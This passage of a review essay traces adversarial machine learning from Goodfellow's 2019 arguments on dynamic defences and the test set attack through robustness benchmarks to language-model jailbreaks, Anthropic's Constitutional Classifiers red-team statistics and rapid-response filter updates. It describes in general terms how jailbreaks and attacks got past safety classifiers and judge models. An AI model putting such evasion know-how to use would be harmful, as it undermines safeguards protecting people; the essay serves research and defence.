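An attacker can now use each mistake only once. The model makes errors on new inputs at the natural rate r and refuses to classify old ones, so on average its error rate under attack cannot exceed r. This works well where a refusal does little harm. A spam filter, for example, can mark as spam any message it refuses to classify.

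If the system has to give an answer, it can choose a class at random whenever an input repeats. With 10 classes, a random answer is wrong 90% of the time, so this barely hinders an attacker who will settle for any mistake. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog, gets it only 10% of the time. That attacker also has a longer search to begin with. Goodfellow roughly estimates this by dividing r by the number of classes, which raises 100 tries to 1,000.

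The table compares these systems for r = 1%, 10 classes and 10,000 queries from an attacker who will accept any mistake.

| System | What the attacker does | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Finds one mistake and repeats it | about 99% |
| Memory, abstains on repeats | Finds one mistake and repeats it | about 0.01% |
| Memory, abstains on repeats | Sends only new inputs | about 1% |
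| Memory, random answer to repeats | Finds one mistake and repeats it | about 89% |
| Memory, either version | Collects 10,000 different mistakes in advance | 100% |

The last attack requires a copy of the classifier. At r = 1%, the attacker runs about a million ordinary inputs through the copy, keeps the 10,000 the copy gets wrong, and sends each once. Goodfellow hoped a better dynamic defence would change unpredictably enough for the attacker's copy to go out of date.

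Goodfellow presented the memorisation defence as a toy, meant only to show that a dynamic model can beat every fixed one against at least one attack. In real use it would refuse many legitimate requests. For example, if a company sends the same email to two customers and both mail programs submit it to the filter, the second gets no answer. An attacker could also add a little noise to each repeat, and the defender would then have to reject near matches as well.

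That contest began in July 2019, when Chen, Carlini and Wagner, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, described a defence that keeps a history of queries and looks for sequences that seem intended to build an adversarial example. The same paper introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past such defences. Rejecting near matches also makes the problem of honest repeats worse. Stills from a security camera all look alike, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some defences of this kind may flag them as an attack. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms, and derived upper limits on how many attacks such defences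 can detect.

Goodfellow was "fairly confident" that a successful defence would need a dynamic model, but he doubted that this would be enough. He compared security to a logical AND, which fails if any part is missing, so adding a dynamic model alone might bring no measurable benefit. Other parts might include abstaining on inputs near the boundary between two classes, asking people to label suspicious inputs, and limiting how many queries each user can make.

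### Lower error or a moving target

Gilmer and colleagues had used the test set attack to question whether research on small changes had a security motive. Many defences made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the undefended model did, which made them more vulnerable to this attack. They concluded that researchers should assume a higher natural error rate makes a system less secure, and advised them either to study realistic attackers or to justify work on small changes on grounds other than security.

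Goodfellow was one of the paper's five authors, but he disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection. His co-authors argued that a model with mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that it matters whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that their volume is mostly irrelevant. The inputs that FGSM produces take up no volume, but an attacker can find them with one calculation and they fool most undefended models.

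In his 2019 paper, Goodfellow went further and argued that reducing r only delays an attacker who can repeat a mistake. The formula above supports him when the number of queries is unlimited, but a low r can be an effective defence when it is limited. If r is 0.1% and the system blocks each attacker after 20 queries, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of finding even one mistake. This protection works only if the attacker can't open new accounts or get a copy of the model. Goodfellow's case for dynamic models is therefore strongest for services that anyone can query freely and anonymously.

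### The argument from geometry

Irpan agreed with most of the workshop talk, including the complaint that researchers were focusing too much on small changes. Irpan's own doubts went further, and rested on a theorem about high-dimensional space in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), another paper Goodfellow co-wrote.

In that paper, the task is to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest mistake is at most about

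Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

In this formula, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the limit to about 0.21.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. The best way to keep mistakes far from most points is to pack them all into a cap around one pole. But even a cap with only 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator, so most points are close to its edge. One trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a search still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

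Irpan concluded that any classifier that makes errors will have adversarial examples, whatever defences one adds. Defences might still prevent every efficient search from finding these examples, but Irpan thought this unlikely and expected defence research to be useful mainly as a source of extra training data.

The theorem supports less than that, and Irpan admitted not having read the full paper. The theorem applies only to data spread evenly over spheres, and photographs fill their space far less evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a warning about geometry and says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Results on CIFAR-10 are also evidence against applying the theorem directly to images. Networks trained on the spheres were already close to the theorem's limit, so they could become more robust only by making fewer mistakes.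 On CIFAR-10, PGD training made a network much more robust even though the network then made more mistakes on ordinary images, which suggests that standard image classifiers were far from any such limit.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Mądry distinguished features that people can recognise from features that they cannot, and placed the cause of adversarial examples in the data. He presented this distinction at another of the conference's workshops, on debugging machine-learning models, according to the ICLR (2019) programme. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Mądry co-wrote, gave the full account the same month.

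The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

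To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that people would still call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

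In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labelled as cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs cats and score below chance. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns in the tiny changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images. This helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns from similar data.

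The experiment shows that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, but there are others. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not rely on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Their account gives a better reason than security to keep studying the norm-ball game. Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that people cannot see, which may make its decisions easier to explain. But it doesn't protect against the test set attack, because a network that uses only robust features still makes some mistakes on ordinary images. It may make more of them, because it doesn't use some useful information.

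### Carlini on progress

On 23 May, 17 days after Goodfellow's workshop talk, Nicholas Carlini gave a keynote in San Francisco called *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019). The question "Have we even made any progress?" appeared twice on his slides. He compared three years of improvement in GAN images with six years of work on adversarial examples, and called the latter "less impressive". He also went through defences from six conferences between 2016 and 2018. Attacks had broken all the defences he reviewed from four of the conferences, most from a fifth and some from the sixth.

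Carlini still wrote in his abstract for the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (2019) that the field "undeniably is making progress", and in his slides he proposed measuring progress by how much researchers learn, not by how much robustness they gain. By that measure, a defence can be useful even if it is broken. The failures at ICLR 2018, for example, had taught researchers to recognise defences that only hide the gradient. Goodfellow wanted researchers to change the problem they were working on, while much of Carlini's advice was about evaluating defences honestly, by designing a new attack for each one and checking that the attack works. Carlini also asked for meaningful threat models, and he thought the field had learned less than he had hoped.

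## What became of the two talks' claims, mid-2019 to 2026

### Scores in the norm-ball game

Goodfellow had called the norm-ball game a toy, but it has the best record of scores in the field. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. On CIFAR-10, with changes to pixel values limited to the usual 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, most entries from 2019 score between 45% and 55%. One reached 59.5% using extra unlabelled images. The top entry, from 2024, scores 73.71%.

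That record is now two years old. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended models on the list, none of them newer than 2024. Much of the field had moved on to language models by then, so the gap need not mean that the method has hit a limit. Bunzel also reports 75.28% for the second-place model, while the leaderboard shows 73.10%. The leaderboard's organisers look for the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, so their figure probably comes from an attack that did better than AutoAttack.

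Reaching the 2019 level of robustness now takes much less computation. Training on one-step attacks requires far less computation than training on PGD, but it can collapse, after which the network resists the one-step attack but no stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs that used it. The resulting small network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than a larger network from 2019.

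Robust models still make more mistakes on ordinary images than undefended ones do. The top entry gets 6.3% of them wrong, half the rate of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, but the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison gets only 0.5% wrong. An attacker using the test set attack would therefore need about 16 tries on average to find a mistake in the robust model and 200 in the undefended one. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

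### The limits of scale, and of people

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the top entry and estimated how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the loss under attack. The simplest version is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

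where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E stays. In the full formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fit predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%.

Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the compute used for the record model, which took a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate is very rough, because it extrapolates over more than nine orders of magnitude in compute from runs that covered only about three. Even if it were off by a factor of 1,000, the target would still be far out of practical reach, and the team concluded that the problem needs better algorithms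 and architectures.

To check whether the 90% ceiling was an artefact of the formula, three team members classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record model had got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time. Their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

Some of the images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid, based on the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. In 39% of those, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

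Three raters from one team are a small sample, and the comparison favors them because the attack targeted the network, not human vision. But the invalid images are good evidence for Goodfellow's complaint about the norm ball, since even changes inside it can alter what a picture shows. They also extend the 2018 experiment on human vision, in which people were fooled only when they saw the images briefly, by showing that images made to attack a robust network can mislead people who have time to look.

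In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". The gap is now about 17 percentage points on the valid CIFAR-10 images. Larger images remain harder for machines. The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% accuracy against changes half as large as those used on CIFAR-10.

### Language models

Goodfellow and Gilmer had urged researchers to look beyond small changes to images. Work on language models did so, but it lacked a clear measure of progress. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and measure.

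Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, and it makes sense to require the attacker to stay close to the original. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to and may use any text. But if every harmful output counts as a success, so does getting the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker already has.

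Adversarial training is also much less effective on text, because it relies on gradients to find strong attacks, and gradients are a poor guide when the input is made of separate symbols. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Developers can train a model against known attacks, but they have no substitute for gradients that can generate the worst ones.

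Researchers must then decide whether each answer was harmful. They usually use another language model as the judge, but it may count a harmless answer as a successful attack or be open to attack itself. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect safety score, so a test must measure usefulness too, across the many tasks people use language models for. Companies often change their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat the test.

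Rando and colleagues respond to the objection that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true in general, but argue that security depends on the worst case, which has barely improved. They also respond to the objection that progress looks slower because researchers have finally taken on real security problems. They agree that attacks on deployed systems are worth demonstrating even when nobody can define harm exactly, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm-ball game. Goodfellow held a similar view of the game in 2018.

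### What filters achieve

Some developers put separate classifiers around the language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about harmful and permitted content. The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%.

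In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that got past this design. They replaced it with classifiers that judge the answer together with the prompt. The newest version first checks the language model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier.

Anthropic had people try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

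| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Two stages, starting with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the newest version flagged one request in 2,000. The evidence for the fall in cost is stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. If the newest system were as easy to break as the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing.

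In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the newest system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the main programme had found such attacks on the earlier two-stage system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kinds that had worked on the older classifiers, and a model's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

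### Safeguards that change after release

A filter like this is a fixed model until its developer replaces it, so an attack that works today will keep working until then. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed putting less effort into perfect resistance and more into spotting new attacks and blocking them quickly.

They tested the idea on six types of jailbreak. For each type, the defender saw one successful example, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar ones for different harmful requests. The defender used these, together with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that screens the user's input. This cut the success rate of the same types of attack more than 240-fold and of new variants more than 15-fold, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. After the update, attacks succeeded an average of 12% of the time without the generated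 examples and about 1.3% with them.

This shows that a filter can learn to recognize a family of attacks from one example. It is weaker evidence that the filter would stop a determined opponent, because the researchers chose the variants and nobody studied the updated filter to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks that exploit it. The approach also assumes that the developer notices the first successful attack and that a few successes do little harm before the update arrives.

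Goodfellow's arithmetic for the test set attack shows how much that last condition matters. If an attacker needs 198,000 attempts to find a jailbreak, as in the newest Anthropic test, and can then use it 10,000 times before the developer blocks it, only about 5% of all the attacker's queries succeed. That would be an excellent defence against spam, but even one success may be too many when the attacker wants instructions for making a weapon.

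These updates support Goodfellow's premise that a fixed defence fails once somebody finds a repeatable mistake, but they do not test his proposed remedy, a dynamic model that would change its behaviour with every input. An attack on such a model could stop working as soon as someone had used it, before anyone noticed. Rapid response and Anthropic's new classifiers instead produce a series of fixed models, and an attacker can study each one for as long as it is in use.

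Models that change are also hard to evaluate. Croce and colleagues admit only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation step during classification, because other defences often just obstruct the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that compares each image with a reference point for every class, and calculates those points partly from the batch of images it is classifying. A tiny change to the input can shift the reference points abruptly, so standard attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is. Wang had to build several smoother substitutes and attack those instead. The kind of model Goodfellow wanted would probably need a purpose-built attack before anyone could trust its score.

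### From GANs to diffusion models

The invited talk centred on GANs, but diffusion models have since replaced them as the main image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Training minimises one loss function for one network, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, as GANs do.

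Diffusion models helped set the CIFAR-10 robustness record. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 300 million different synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000. Of the generators they compared, a diffusion model guided by a GAN-style discriminator had the best image quality.

Diffusion models' weakness is that they need many steps, whereas a GAN needs a single pass. One generator in the same study had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 1.82 with 20 steps but 35.54 with five (lower is better). Developers have therefore returned to using discriminators to train faster versions of diffusion models. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), Sauer and colleagues trained a fast model to imitate a slow one and used a discriminator to penalise unrealistic results. The fast model needed one to four steps.

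*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang et al., 2025) argued that GANs had also suffered from outdated designs and a poor choice of loss. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages the generator from producing only a few kinds of picture. The training also penalises steep gradients in the discriminator, at both real and generated images. The paper proved that training with these changes converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, unlike the toy game, in which the players circle and drift away. The simplified GAN beat StyleGAN2, an older leading model, on several standard image sets and compared well with diffusion models. The images in these tests were fairly small and came from limited collections, so the result does not show that GANs can match diffusion models at producing any picture a user describes.

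### Labels, privacy and fairness

Adversarial methods also became less common for learning from few labels. The usual approach now is to train a large model on huge amounts of mostly unlabelled data and then adapt it with a few examples or written instructions. In their human study, Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 only instructions and no labelled CIFAR-10 images, and it correctly classified 44% of the pictures that had fooled the record model. Virtual adversarial training now has another use, as Rando and colleagues list versions of it among the defences for language models. These versions apply the small changes to the model's internal representations instead of its input.

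Privacy researchers have largely stopped using GANs. Developers who want differential privacy now usually limit each training example's influence on the gradient and add random noise, which needs no second network. Researchers still test for leaks by acting as attackers, for example by trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The results are harder to interpret for language models. A model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having trained on the book, and retraining a large model without one document to see what difference it makes costs too much.

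Fairness methods that train a predictor against an adversary, which tries to guess a sensitive attribute, are still in use. Two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include versions of this approach alongside methods that need no adversary.

### Goodfellow's own view in 2025

In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), Goodfellow traced the idea for GANs to an argument at a going-away party in Montreal in May 2014. Fellow students wanted to judge generated pictures by comparing their statistics with those of real ones, including the products of every set of three pixels. He told them that no computer they had could hold so many triplets, and suggested letting a second neural network learn which features to compare. They objected that training one network was hard enough. Goodfellow went home, adapted code from an earlier paper, and was generating handwritten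 digits that night.

Eleven years later he called the objection fair and said it was a large part of why GANs were no longer the state of the art. He said GANs had started the progress in image generation, and simpler methods had then overtaken them.

He also thought that image generators had outgrown the goal he set in 2014, which was for a GAN to produce new examples of the same kind as its training data. He called this imagination but not creativity. Some newer systems are also rewarded for pictures that people rate highly. In January 2019 he had described using a discriminator to supply such a reward. By 2025 his example of a reward was human taste, and he found it hard to argue that a system trained on it was not creative.

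Goodfellow told Le Random that he had expected GANs to be "the flavor of the year". He was less surprised that they became popular than that their popularity lasted at least five years, and he noted that many image generators still used adversarial training as a component.
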